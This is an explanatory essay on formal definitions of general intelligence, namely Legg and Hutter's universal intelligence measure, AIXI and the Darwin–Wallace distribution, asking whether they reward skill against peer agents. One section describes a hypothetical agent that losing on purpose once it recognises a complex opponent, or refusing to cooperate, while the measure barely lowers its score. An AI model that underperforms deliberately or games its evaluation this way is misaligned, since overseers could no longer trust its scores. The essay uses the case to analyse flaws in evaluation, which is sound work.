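# Whether formal definitions of general intelligence capture performance against peer minds

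## The universal intelligence measure and what counts as a peer

The universal intelligence measure is a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to any agent, whether a program, an animal or a person. An agent's score is the reward it can expect, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to formalize the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, anchors its informal definitions of human-level and superhuman AI to this measure.

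Environments often contain other agents. A chess player's environment includes an opponent, and each tries to work out the other's plans. A high average score over all environments may not imply success against an opponent who has about the same ability and adjusts to what the player does. Whether it does depends on how Legg and Hutter's construction of the measure treats such an opponent.

### The loop and the formula

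The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by reward. An environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses each round how many of two coins will land heads, sees the result, and collects a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

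The agent, π, is a rule (or policy) that gives a probability for each possible next action, given the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment, μ, is a rule of the same form for the next observation and reward. Neither definition restricts what goes on inside. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E.

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. To keep it finite, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1; some later authors discount future rewards instead. E contains every such environment that is computable, meaning that a program could calculate its probabilities. A computable environment can still be random, just as a program can calculate a fair coin's probability of landing heads without being able to predict the toss.

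K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, compare a Lisp-like machine, on which environments made of lists have short programs, with a Prolog-like one, on which environments with logical rules have short programs. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But the weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so a 20-bit imitation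 program can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million.

### Why simple environments count most

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, since any positive weight, repeated forever, adds up to infinity. A finite set can have equal weights, but they can make the score useless. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved this for a finite version of the measure in which the environments are machines with a limited number of internal states and never return to a state they have left. Changing only the reward for one action in one state of such a machine produces another machine in the set. The agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches that state, and it can't use the reward to choose better next time because the machine never returns there. So for every environment that gives a high reward for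 a choice, an otherwise identical environment gives a low one. If all machines of the same size have equal weight, every agent gets exactly the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

One agent can therefore outscore another only if the weighting favours some environments, and a useful weighting must favour those where the past helps predict the future. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8 an intelligent person expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that makes the simpler guess will be right more often if simple environments carry more weight. The weight halves with each added bit of complexity because a bit can take two values, and this halving keeps the sum of all weights at or below 1, so that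 Υ lies between 0 and 1.

Hibbard was not fully persuaded that simpler environments should get more weight. Favoring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but this measure uses them as questions, and longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard also recognized that there is little room to change this, because the weights of infinitely many environments must have a finite total and so must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

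For example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and an agent scores 1 where it succeeds and 0 where it fails.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.3125** | **0.2510** |

Agent A scores 1/4 + 1/16 and agent B scores 1/4 + 1/1024. Each succeeds in two of the three environments, but A's score is almost a quarter higher. An agent that succeeded in all three would score 0.3135, so failing completely in the 10-bit environment lowers A's score by only about 0.3% of the maximum. If that environment were a game against a clever opponent, losing would barely lower A's score.

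### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter defined the best possible agent, AIXI, some years before the measure existed, and the measure grew out of that work. Before it has observed anything, AIXI assigns probability 2^(−K(μ)) to being in environment μ. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. At each step it considers every possible continuation and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Υ weights environments by the same initial probabilities, so maximising expected reward also maximises Υ, and AIXI has the top score by definition.

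No program can run AIXI. It depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given object. Even with those values, the planning would take far too long. Computable agents can still score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a lookup table that lists AIXI's actions for the first k steps, since discounting means that what happens after a large enough k hardly matters. The proof shows that such a table exists, but not how to fill it in. In practice, Legg and Veness estimate the score by running agents on randomly generated programs and discarding any program that takes too long to respond.

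AIXI's top rank also holds only relative to the reference machine. Hibbard showed that for any environment, some machine gives it a weight of 1/2 and leaves almost no weight for all the others together. On that machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, and every other program starts with a long run of zeros. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another, and that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score close to the maximum. They call these contrived machines unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory criterion for a natural one, and the attempt they discuss, which looked for machines that other machines can easily imitate, had failed. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents,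 which may well be true, but they did not prove it.

### How an opponent becomes part of the environment

The formula has a place for only one agent and one environment, but it can still describe a game if the other players are treated as part of the environment μ. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the construction. In a game, every player takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Suppose the rules by which all players but one choose their actions are fixed. These rules give the probabilities of the other players' moves, and the game determines what observation and reward the remaining player receives as a result. Averaging over everything this player does not see gives a probability for its next observation and reward, given its own history, which is how an environment is defined. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth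 for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same step.

A fixed opponent can still learn, bluff or change tactics after a loss, because only the rule that determines its behaviour is fixed.

Matching pennies is a convenient example. Two players each choose a side of a coin, α or β. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

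| | Player 2: α | Player 2: β |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: α** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: β** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the agent under test is player 2, and player 1 uses a primitive form of prediction, expecting player 2 to repeat its last choice and copying it. The agent then wins whenever it changes its choice, so its best strategy is to alternate. Legg and Hutter describe the same environment, with shrinking rewards to keep the total finite, but they don't include an opponent. Their environment simply rewards alternating between "up" and "down", and they use it to show that an agent needs some memory of its own past actions. The two descriptions are equivalent under the measure, because it represents an opponent only as a source of observations and rewards.

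Both main objections to the measure arise because a program for the combined environment has to reproduce the opponent's play as well as the rules of the game. The first objection is that games against able opponents usually get tiny weights, because the copying player takes very few bits but an able opponent will usually take many more. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), nearly all environments exceed 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. The second objection is that no program can reproduce some opponents, including AIXI. A game against one of them is not generally a computable environment, so it has no guaranteed place in the sum. Genewein and colleagues list AIXI's absence from its own class of environments among the known shortcomings of the theory.

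### Equilibrium and peers

Matching pennies also shows why a responsive opponent poses a different kind of problem from a mechanism. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would have won by switching. Most fixed patterns are not equilibria either. Leike and colleagues consider a player 1 who keeps repeating α, α, β against a player 2 who always plays α. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 one third, but either could win every round by adapting to the other. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Each then wins half the time on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

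Random play guarantees a score of one half against any opponent, but it scores no higher against the copying player, whom an agent with a little memory could beat almost every time. Doing well against simple opponents means finding a pattern and exploiting it. An opponent who is also looking for patterns can exploit any departure from random play, so the agent has to think about what its own behaviour reveals. The question is whether skill against simple opponents brings skill against opponents who also look for patterns.

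A peer is another agent of about the same ability whose behaviour responds to the agent under test. The copying player responds, but it is much less able than an agent that can learn, so it is not that agent's peer. A long, irregular list of moves written out in advance is not a peer either, because it does not react to anything, though it may be very hard to predict. What counts as a peer also depends on the agent under test. A simple learning program has simple peers, a grandmaster has other grandmasters, and AIXI's peers are agents that no computer can run.

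The first of three separate questions is whether the score reflects performance against peers, which depends on how much weight the sum gives to environments that contain them. Genewein and colleagues point out that the sum includes all computable cooperative tasks, and they infer that maximising the score would not, in principle, lead to a "solipsistic" superintelligence rather than a cooperative one. That is a fair point for AIXI's computable partners, but an environment can be in the sum and still have negligible weight. For example, Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, a very low score, below that of an elementary program that keeps a table of past rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess and chess has a small weight. The example shows, as they intended, that narrow machines lack general intelligence, but chess has the same small weight when a general agent plays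 it against a strong opponent.

AIXI, the ideal agent under this measure, learns by shifting belief among the environments it considers possible from the outset. If a game against its equal is not one of them, the usual guarantees about its learning do not cover that game. Giving computable opponents far more weight would not solve this problem.

Only evidence about actual agents can show whether those with high scores do well against peers in practice. Theorems about AIXI and the arithmetic of the weights don't settle the question, because a test can predict things it does not contain. IQ tests, for example, consist largely of short puzzles, but Legg and Hutter note that the results predict academic performance well. Skill in simple environments might or might not carry over to rivals and partners in the same way.

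## How little weight environments with intelligent agents receive

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a practical test for people, animals and programs. They asked whether randomly chosen environments would resemble those in which intelligent species succeed, since much of any animal's environment consists of other living things. Some computable environments contain intelligent beings, but these are extremely complex, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe put the probability of choosing one at random at "almost zero". They concluded that random environments are not a suitable basis for measuring social intelligence.

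They also cite evidence that social intelligence needs its own test. In one study, children and chimpanzees had very similar skills for dealing with the physical world, but the children were better at dealing with the social world. A test of physical skills would have missed that difference.

Applied to the universal intelligence measure, the objection is that an agent's skill against intelligent opponents barely affects its score. An environment with an intelligent opponent must include a program for that opponent, and the program will be long. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the environment has a tiny weight. The score is a weighted sum of rewards, so the reward from that environment barely changes it.

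### An opponent of 10,000 bits

Suppose the shortest program for some opponent takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about half a page of text. Even without counting the rules of the game, an environment with this opponent has a weight of about 2^(−10,000), which is less than 10^(−3,010). Reward in any environment lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that goes from losing every game to winning every game raises its score by less than 10^(−3,010).

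More generally, if two agents earn the same reward in every environment except one with weight w, their scores differ by at most w. So if w is smaller than ε, an agent whose score is known only to be within ε of the maximum may have earned nothing in that environment.

An agent can't always fail in one environment alone. Many environments look the same at the first move, so playing badly from the start would also reduce its reward in simpler ones. But an agent could copy AIXI until, by AIXI's own probabilities, it is at least 50% likely to be facing this particular opponent, and then lose on purpose. It will sometimes be mistaken about the opponent, but the mistaken cases weigh no more in total than the correct ones, so losing on purpose lowers its score by at most 2w. With the 10,000-bit opponent, that is about 10^(−3,010). The agent therefore has an almost perfect score even though it loses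 every game once it recognises its opponent.

In a rough illustration by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the simplest environments, about 16 with complexities of up to 4 bits, would have some 95% of the weight. They remarked that a genius who was not very good at simple things would score badly. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues added that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks, so the measure could rank the program higher.

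Hibbard made the related point that, for every reference machine, a finite set of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score, because the weights have a finite total. But that set can be very large, since the remaining weight shrinks more slowly than any computable rate as the set grows, and its environments need not be simple. So this result alone does not show that environments with intelligent agents belong to the negligible remainder.

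Hibbard also pointed out that complex environments take longer to learn, but the measure gives most of its weight to early rewards, or at least to rewards within some limited period. If this weighting over time is the same in every environment, even the best agents will get almost no reward in very complex ones. An opponent who takes thousands of rounds to understand therefore has little effect on an agent's score, because the game has a tiny weight and most of the reward comes before the agent can use what it has learned about the opponent.

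### One opponent and all possible opponents

The same opponent can appear in infinitely many environments, playing chess in one and bargaining over prices in another, but even together these environments have very little weight. The opponent's replies to every possible course of play over a fixed number of rounds form a finite table. Suppose the shortest program for this table is 10,000 bits long, and a fixed 1,000-bit procedure can extract the table from any environment that contains the opponent. By the coding theorem, a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, any object that a randomly chosen program is fairly likely to produce must have a short program. The table has no short program, so all the environments that contain this opponent have a combined weight of at most about 2^(−9,000).

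No such proof covers all possible opponents, because complex environments are also very numerous. For example, a program with a 30-bit preamble, which specifies that 10,000 bits of content will follow, has a weight of 2^(−10,030). There are 2^10,000 such programs, and if each produces a different environment, their combined weight is at least 2^(−30), or about one billionth. That is more than 10^3,000 times the weight of a single program. If one in a thousand of these environments contained an intelligent opponent, the combined weight of those opponents would be about one in a trillion from this length alone, and every other length would add to it.

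The objection therefore also depends on intelligent programs being sparse. In *Extended subdomains*, Alexander explicitly assumes that almost none of the programs of a given length are intelligent agents. Atari games show why this is plausible. Their characters follow simple scripts, and replacing a script with random code would almost never produce an intelligent character. Nobody has proved the assumption, though, and a proof would first require an exact definition of an intelligent program.

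The share of long programs that contain an intelligent agent can't be exactly zero. If the shortest intelligent agent takes k bits, roughly one in 2^k long programs starts with that agent and uses the remaining bits for something else, such as scenery. The share therefore never falls much below 2^(−k), however long the programs are. Whether that is negligible depends on how short an intelligent agent can be.

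Alexander argues that the problem extends beyond Legg and Hutter's measure, because any collection of simple test cases, and any simple procedure for generating them, will almost never include a truly intelligent opponent. The argument also applies to Legg and Veness's practical version of the measure, which draws programs at random. If intelligent opponents have a combined weight of 10^(−90), for example, a test would need about 10^90 random draws to find one. Alexander proposes letting the environment run a copy of the agent under test, so that an intelligent opponent no longer requires a long program.

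Giving complex environments more weight would not help much if intelligent programs are rare. Hibbard suggested leaving out all environments below some minimum size. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that nobody knows how to choose the minimum, and that without simple environments the test could not score subjects of low intelligence. Their test adapts to the subject, raising the complexity by up to half after each success. But most complex environments are not games against intelligent opponents, and many are little more than long lists of random observations.

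Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe an environment that behaves simply unless the agent performs one particular sequence of n actions, which leads to a complicated part. With two possible actions at each step, a random agent has one chance in 2^n of ever reaching it. An opponent in the complicated part would make the environment more complex without affecting most agents' rewards. For reasons like this, they concluded that a test of social intelligence has to put other agents into the environments deliberately.

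### How short an intelligent opponent could be

Intelligent opponents may not need long programs, because Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length and ignores how long it takes to run. A program that plays chess perfectly needs little more than the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation to the end, though no real computer could finish the search. A few more bits could limit how far ahead the program looks, weakening it to about the level of the agent under test.

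General learners may also have short programs. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing time, although the brute-force versions need impractical amounts of it. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe observed that if a definition of intelligence ignores computing time, building an intelligent system seems easier than it is, because exhaustive search becomes an option.

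This weakens the premise but barely affects the conclusion. A 300-bit program would be extremely short for an intelligent opponent, and its environment would still weigh less than 10^(−90). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that adds the logarithm of the longest response time to the length of the program. Under that measure, needing 10^120 steps to choose a move adds about 400 bits to an opponent's complexity, so brute-force opponents weigh even less.

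A short program might also contain minds without describing any of them. If simple physical laws and a simple starting state eventually lead to life, a program for that whole world could be much shorter than a program for any one of its inhabitants. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that some computable environments contain life, but assumed these environments are very complex. Since running time doesn't reduce an environment's weight, a simple program could simulate billions of years before the agent's first move.

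Minds somewhere in a simulated world don't affect the score unless they affect the agent's rewards, so the program has to put the agent near them. Picking one planet out of 10^24 takes about 80 bits, which alone divides the weight by 10^24. Most of the other planets would be lifeless, and the programs that put the agent on them would be just as short. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly note that a simulated three-dimensional world with realistic physics need not contain any other agents, as on Mars.

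Linking the rewards to the inhabitants may take fewer bits. If the agent earns reward by collecting something that the inhabitants also want, they become its rivals even though the program doesn't mention them. Nobody has calculated how much weight the simplest environment of this kind would receive, so simulated worlds leave some doubt about the objection. But such a world would contribute noticeably to the score only if its full description, including the agent's location and the reward rule, were very simple.

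### The choice of reference machine

These weights all depend on the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say only that the probability of environments with intelligent life is almost zero for "many" reference machines. In a footnote, they accept that some reference machine could give social environments high weight, roughly reproducing their own proposal, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, which favours agents that earn reward among other agents. But they add that finding this machine would be much the same as defining the distribution.

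Switching to a new machine can shorten an environment's program by at most the length of the program the old machine needs to simulate the new one. If the switch shortens an opponent's program from 10,000 bits to 1, that simulation program must be at least 9,999 bits long, so the designer has in effect built the opponent into the new machine. Alexander describes a programming language in which a single character stands for an entire intelligent program. Intelligent programs are not sparse in that language, but only because someone already had one when designing it.

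Hibbard's contrived machine gives one chosen environment a weight of 1/2 and all the others together almost none. If the chosen environment is a chess game against a strong opponent, nearly all of the score depends on that game. Hibbard also considered an environment with a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. The environment uses the table to give AIXI no reward at those steps, while another agent receives the full reward. If this environment has a weight of 1/2 and most of the reward comes early, the other agent can score higher than AIXI. AIXI is guaranteed the top rank only when it uses the same machine as the score, and here the two machines differ. Giving enough weight to an opponent who anticipates an agent can therefore overturn the ranking.

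Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI may never overcome a bad choice of machine, however much experience it has, because it does not explore enough to lose its initial bias. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes some extreme cases, including an "indifference prior" that makes all behaviour equally good. This prior uses a machine that includes extra versions of each environment, which secretly swap the agent's two possible actions at certain steps. There is one version for every pattern of swaps over an opening period, and each adds the same length to the program. An action that is good in one version is therefore bad in another. If rewards after the opening period don't count, every policy has the same expected reward, and skill against opponents makes no difference.

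A "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy as long as its expected future reward does not get too close to zero. If the policy is to always play α in matching pennies, AIXI might lose most rounds to an observant opponent and never try β. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), better exploration can reduce such problems. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were real. This helps the agent learn but does not change how much each environment counts towards the score.

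The weight objection therefore can't be proved for every machine, but it is still strong for ordinary programming languages, which have no intelligent opponents built in. Alexander considers sparseness plausible for natural programming languages of this kind. The objection is most secure for opponents whose shortest programs run to thousands of bits, because a modest translation program can't offset that length. If some intelligent opponents need only a few hundred bits, the choice between two ordinary languages could matter much more.

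### Cooperative tasks and the exchange of 2026

A dispute in 2026 raised the question of whether it is enough for the measure to include other agents. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise an approach to AI that treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Citing Legg and Hutter among others, they say it assumes that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy, that conditions after deployment match those in training, and that other agents are merely part of what the system has to predict. They argue that a system built on these assumptions might solve every stationary task, meaning every task that does not change in response to the system, but would still be unlikely to cooperate, because people, institutions and other AI systems would adapt to it.

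In one of Trivedi and colleagues' examples, AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although each system does its own job well. The researchers call such behaviour self-undermining because the more a system exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason those agents have to change it. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition between individuals.

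Suppose an agent trains at matching pennies against a player who copies its last choice. The agent learns to alternate and wins almost every round. It then loses every round against a player who notices the alternation and predicts each choice. Trivedi and colleagues define the gap between training and deployment as the difference between the two results, which here is almost 1, the largest possible. Random play has no gap because it does equally well against both players.

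Genewein and colleagues argued, in reply to this paper, that the measure already includes all computable cooperative tasks. They added that computable tasks go far beyond stationary ones, and they extended their conclusion to agents that maximise the score only approximately. Joel Leibo is an author of both works.

Universal intelligence allows for environments that respond to the agent. For example, a single environment can include restaurants that start overbooking after they see phantom reservations, because a fixed rule can describe how they respond. The main limitation is that an environment can respond only to what the agent has done. It cannot respond to the agent's policy, as a person might after reading its code, unless the definition also allows extended environments, which can run the agent. Trivedi and colleagues say they are setting aside definitions of superintelligence, including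 universal intelligence, and criticising the methods people use to build and test AI.

Including cooperative tasks does not answer the objection about weight, however, though it comes closest for an agent that maximises the score exactly, such as AIXI. AIXI can recover from giving the true environment a very low initial probability. If each round of play is twice as likely under the true environment as under its rivals, 10,000 rounds make up for a disadvantage of 10,000 bits. A low weight therefore does not by itself stop AIXI from learning about a computable partner, although AIXI may explore too little, and the set excludes opponents that no program can reproduce.

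An approximate maximiser has no such guarantee. The agent that recognises a 10,000-bit opponent and loses on purpose still gets almost the highest possible score. An agent could also refuse to cooperate with a 10,000-bit partner, and its score would fall just as little. So the reply fails for approximate maximisers, which are the best agents anyone can build.

Genewein and colleagues partly accept this in a footnote. They write that building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably require careful training and evaluation that go beyond today's practice of scoring systems on many mostly static tasks. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI meant to be useful in this one. As possible remedies, they discuss using a different reference machine and training systems on as much data as possible from interesting sources.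 Either would change the weights, but someone would still have to decide how much weight other agents should get.

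## Weighting environments by the agents that succeed in them

The Darwin–Wallace distribution weights environments so that they normally include other agents. An agent becomes more probable in the distribution by earning reward among other agents, much as natural selection favours animals that do well among other animals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed it in 2011 and named it after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. They argued that intelligence evolved through dealings with other living beings, so a definition of intelligence should place an agent among others of similar intelligence. They also had a practical reason to look for a more social test: people had just scored no better than a simple learning program on a test without other agents.

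### People and a learning program take the same test

That test came from the ANYNT project, which tried to turn formal definitions of intelligence into a test for people, animals and machines. The player moves between a few connected cells. Two other figures, Good and Evil, each repeat a fixed sequence of moves through the same cells. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, but nobody tells the player which is which. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a player who moves at random averages 0.

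In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the test to 20 students and staff of a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. Everyone did seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 350 moves in total. Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.506). Rewards fell as the patterns became more complex, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. The exercises therefore varied in difficulty as intended, but the test did not distinguish people from a program the researchers did not consider very intelligent.

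They mainly blamed the choice of environments. Favouring simple patterns had left no room for rich interaction, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. But other explanations are possible. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, that the environments were small enough for Q-learning's table, contained no noise, and didn't let people apply what they had learned in one exercise to another. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings for 1,000 sessions each, while people took a single test designed to last about 20 minutes. The test failed to separate people from Q-learning, but the result doesn't show that the lack of social opponents was the reason.

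### How the distribution works

The construction starts with a base environment that has places for m agents. It treats them all alike, with the same possible actions, observations and rewards, so that only behaviour can make one more successful than another. Both the environment and the agents are random programs, and shorter programs are more probable. The starting distribution is

p₀(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) · 2^(−K(π₁)) · … · 2^(−K(π_m))

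where μ is the base environment and π₁ to π_m are the agents. Every agent then acts and receives a reward. After each step, an agent dies with probability

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where R is its average reward so far, and δ and ε are constants. An agent with the best possible average, 1, dies with probability ε, and one with the worst, −1, dies with probability δ + ε. A new random agent takes the place of each dead one. With a small probability c, a new random environment also replaces the old one while the surviving agents stay. This favours agents that can adapt over those that merely suit one environment.

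Let q_i(π) be the probability that a given place holds agent π after i steps. The Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree i is

p_i(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) · q_i(π₁) · … · q_i(π_m)

The environments stay simple at every degree, and only the agents change. Replacing 2^(−K) with these weights in the universal intelligence measure gives a different measure for each choice of i and m.

An example has four agents, δ = 0.6 and ε = 0.05. One agent always plays α, one alternates between α and β, one plays at random, and one is a learner that detects simple patterns. The learner's program is much longer than the others, so it was unlikely to be drawn. In the first round, every pair plays many games of matching pennies, taking each role equally often and scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learner beats the constant player and the alternator almost every time, and all other pairs break even.

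Suppose the constant player then dies and the random draw replaces it with another simple program, which always plays β. Suppose the environment also changes to a game in which both players earn 1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ. The learner now does well by matching the kinds of pattern it previously exploited. If both rounds are equally long, the results are roughly as follows.

| Agent | Average after round 1 | Chance of dying | Average after round 2 | Chance of dying |
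|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always α | −0.33 | 45% | – | – |
| Always β (new) | – | – | 0.33 | 25% |
| Alternator | −0.33 | 45% | 0 | 35% |
| Random player | 0 | 35% | 0 | 35% |
| Learner | 0.67 | 15% | 0.67 | 15% |

Against these opponents, the learner has a 72% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with 42% for the random player and 36% for the alternator. An agent whose only skill was avoiding a match with its opponent would have lost its advantage when the game changed.

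The formula for degree i multiplies the agents' separate probabilities, as if they were independent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but chose it because it makes the distribution easier to analyse and approximate. The assumption disadvantages agents that thrive only as partners. Two agents that share a signalling code, for example, may survive together for a long time, but the formula mostly pairs each of them with other agents.

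### How much selection can change the weights

The learner in the example survived well once it was present, but intelligent agents with long programs are extremely unlikely to be drawn. Whether selection can overcome this depends on how the process replaces dead agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow replacements to be drawn either from the original distribution, which favours short programs, or from the current one, which already reflects some selection.

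If replacements come from the original distribution, selection has very little effect. A place can have at most i + 1 occupants in i steps, including the first, and each draw produces a given 10,000-bit agent with probability of about 2^(−10,000). The probability that this agent holds the place after i steps is therefore at most about (i + 1) · 2^(−10,000), even if it never dies. After a billion steps the probability is still below 10^(−3,000), so this version barely weakens the weight objection to the universal intelligence measure.

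Drawing replacements from the current distribution is much more powerful because success compounds. Suppose a 10,000-bit agent has a 15% chance of dying each round when the average is 35%. Its share of the population grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, since it loses 15% of its places but gains a proportional share of the 35% of all places that become free. If it keeps this advantage, it can go from 2^(−10,000) to a substantial share in about 38,000 rounds. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) restates the distribution in this second form, drawing each generation's replacements from the one before.

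This growth is only theoretical, however, because a simulation with any feasible number of agents would never draw the 10,000-bit agent and so could not select it. Biological evolution avoids this problem by building complex animals through many small changes to simpler ones. The Darwin–Wallace process has no mutation or inheritance, so a complex agent has to appear complete in a single draw.

### Using certified agents as opponents

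Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore proposed a practical substitute that uses existing agents. Testers put a first group of agents of unknown ability into a range of multi-agent environments and measure their average rewards. They keep most of the best agents, remove most of the worst, and add some new ones. Agents certified at one level become the opponents and partners in the test for the next. The procedure needs no human judges or language, and it could in principle continue far beyond human ability.

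They recognised that a highly intelligent agent might score worse than a less intelligent one at a low level, and suggested that testers might reintroduce the more intelligent agent at a higher level, where it could eventually find its right place. That helps an agent that scored badly through bad luck, but a certificate still shows only success against a particular group. If every agent in the group falls for the same trick, the test will promote agents that exploit it, and those agents will then set the standard for the next level.

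*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The paper replaces the people with programs. The simplest version has no judge, and the program under test plays matching pennies against reference programs drawn from some distribution. That distribution is hard to choose. If short programs are the most probable, the highest scores go to agents that are good at beating very simple opponents, even if they lose to complex ones.

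Their solution is to update the distribution repeatedly. In each round, the testers draw a set of agents, play each of them against opponents from the same distribution, and calculate its average score. An agent's new probability is proportional to

r · (old probability) + (1 − r) · (score)

where r sets how slowly the distribution changes. Suppose there are two agents with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores of 0.3 and 0.7, and r is 0.5. After one round the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the scores stay the same, they are 0.45 and 0.55 after two, so the better player has overtaken the simpler one. This is faster than the Darwin–Wallace process because the score is added to the old probability, so even a very improbable agent can gain a large share in one round. But it must be drawn first, and the researchers considered the procedure intractable even with sampling and time limits.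 They suggested combining a milder preference for simple agents with a rating system like the one used in chess.

They also show that results between pairs of agents may not give a consistent ranking. In their example, three simple deterministic programs play matching pennies in both roles. The second beats the first and ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Average scores still rank the programs, but the order depends on how often each opponent appears. The first program ranks above the second if the third is a common enough opponent. Selecting agents by average reward therefore doesn't necessarily lead to agents that do better against every opponent.

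### Learning programs in competition and cooperation

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested what happens when other agents join the ANYNT test. They used three learning programs (Q-learning and two variants of it, SARSA and QV-learning) and three agents that did not learn. Of the non-learning agents, an "oracle" knew where Good would go next, a "follower" moved to Good whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and the third moved at random. All environments had nine cells, and each result came from 100 environments.

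On their own, the three learning programs improved slowly. They took about 10,000 moves to come close to the follower, which averaged a little over 0.5. The researchers then put all six agents into the same environment and made agents in the same cell split the reward. The oracle and the follower earned less than before but still did well. The learning programs did no better than the random agent, which now averaged slightly below 0 because the others took most of the positive rewards.

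Strong rivals were not the main cause of the learning programs' low scores, since the programs still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 moves without the oracle and the follower. When the random agent was also removed and the three learning programs had 100,000 moves, Q-learning and SARSA reached nearly 0.2 and QV-learning about 0.1.

The researchers attributed this to the tables these programs have to fill in, which grow with each extra agent. With Good, Evil and one player on nine cells, there are 648 possible arrangements, since Good and Evil cannot share a cell. Adding five more players raises the number to about 38 million, far more than a program can visit in 10,000 moves. With three players there are about 52,000 arrangements, which fits the partial recovery over 100,000 moves.

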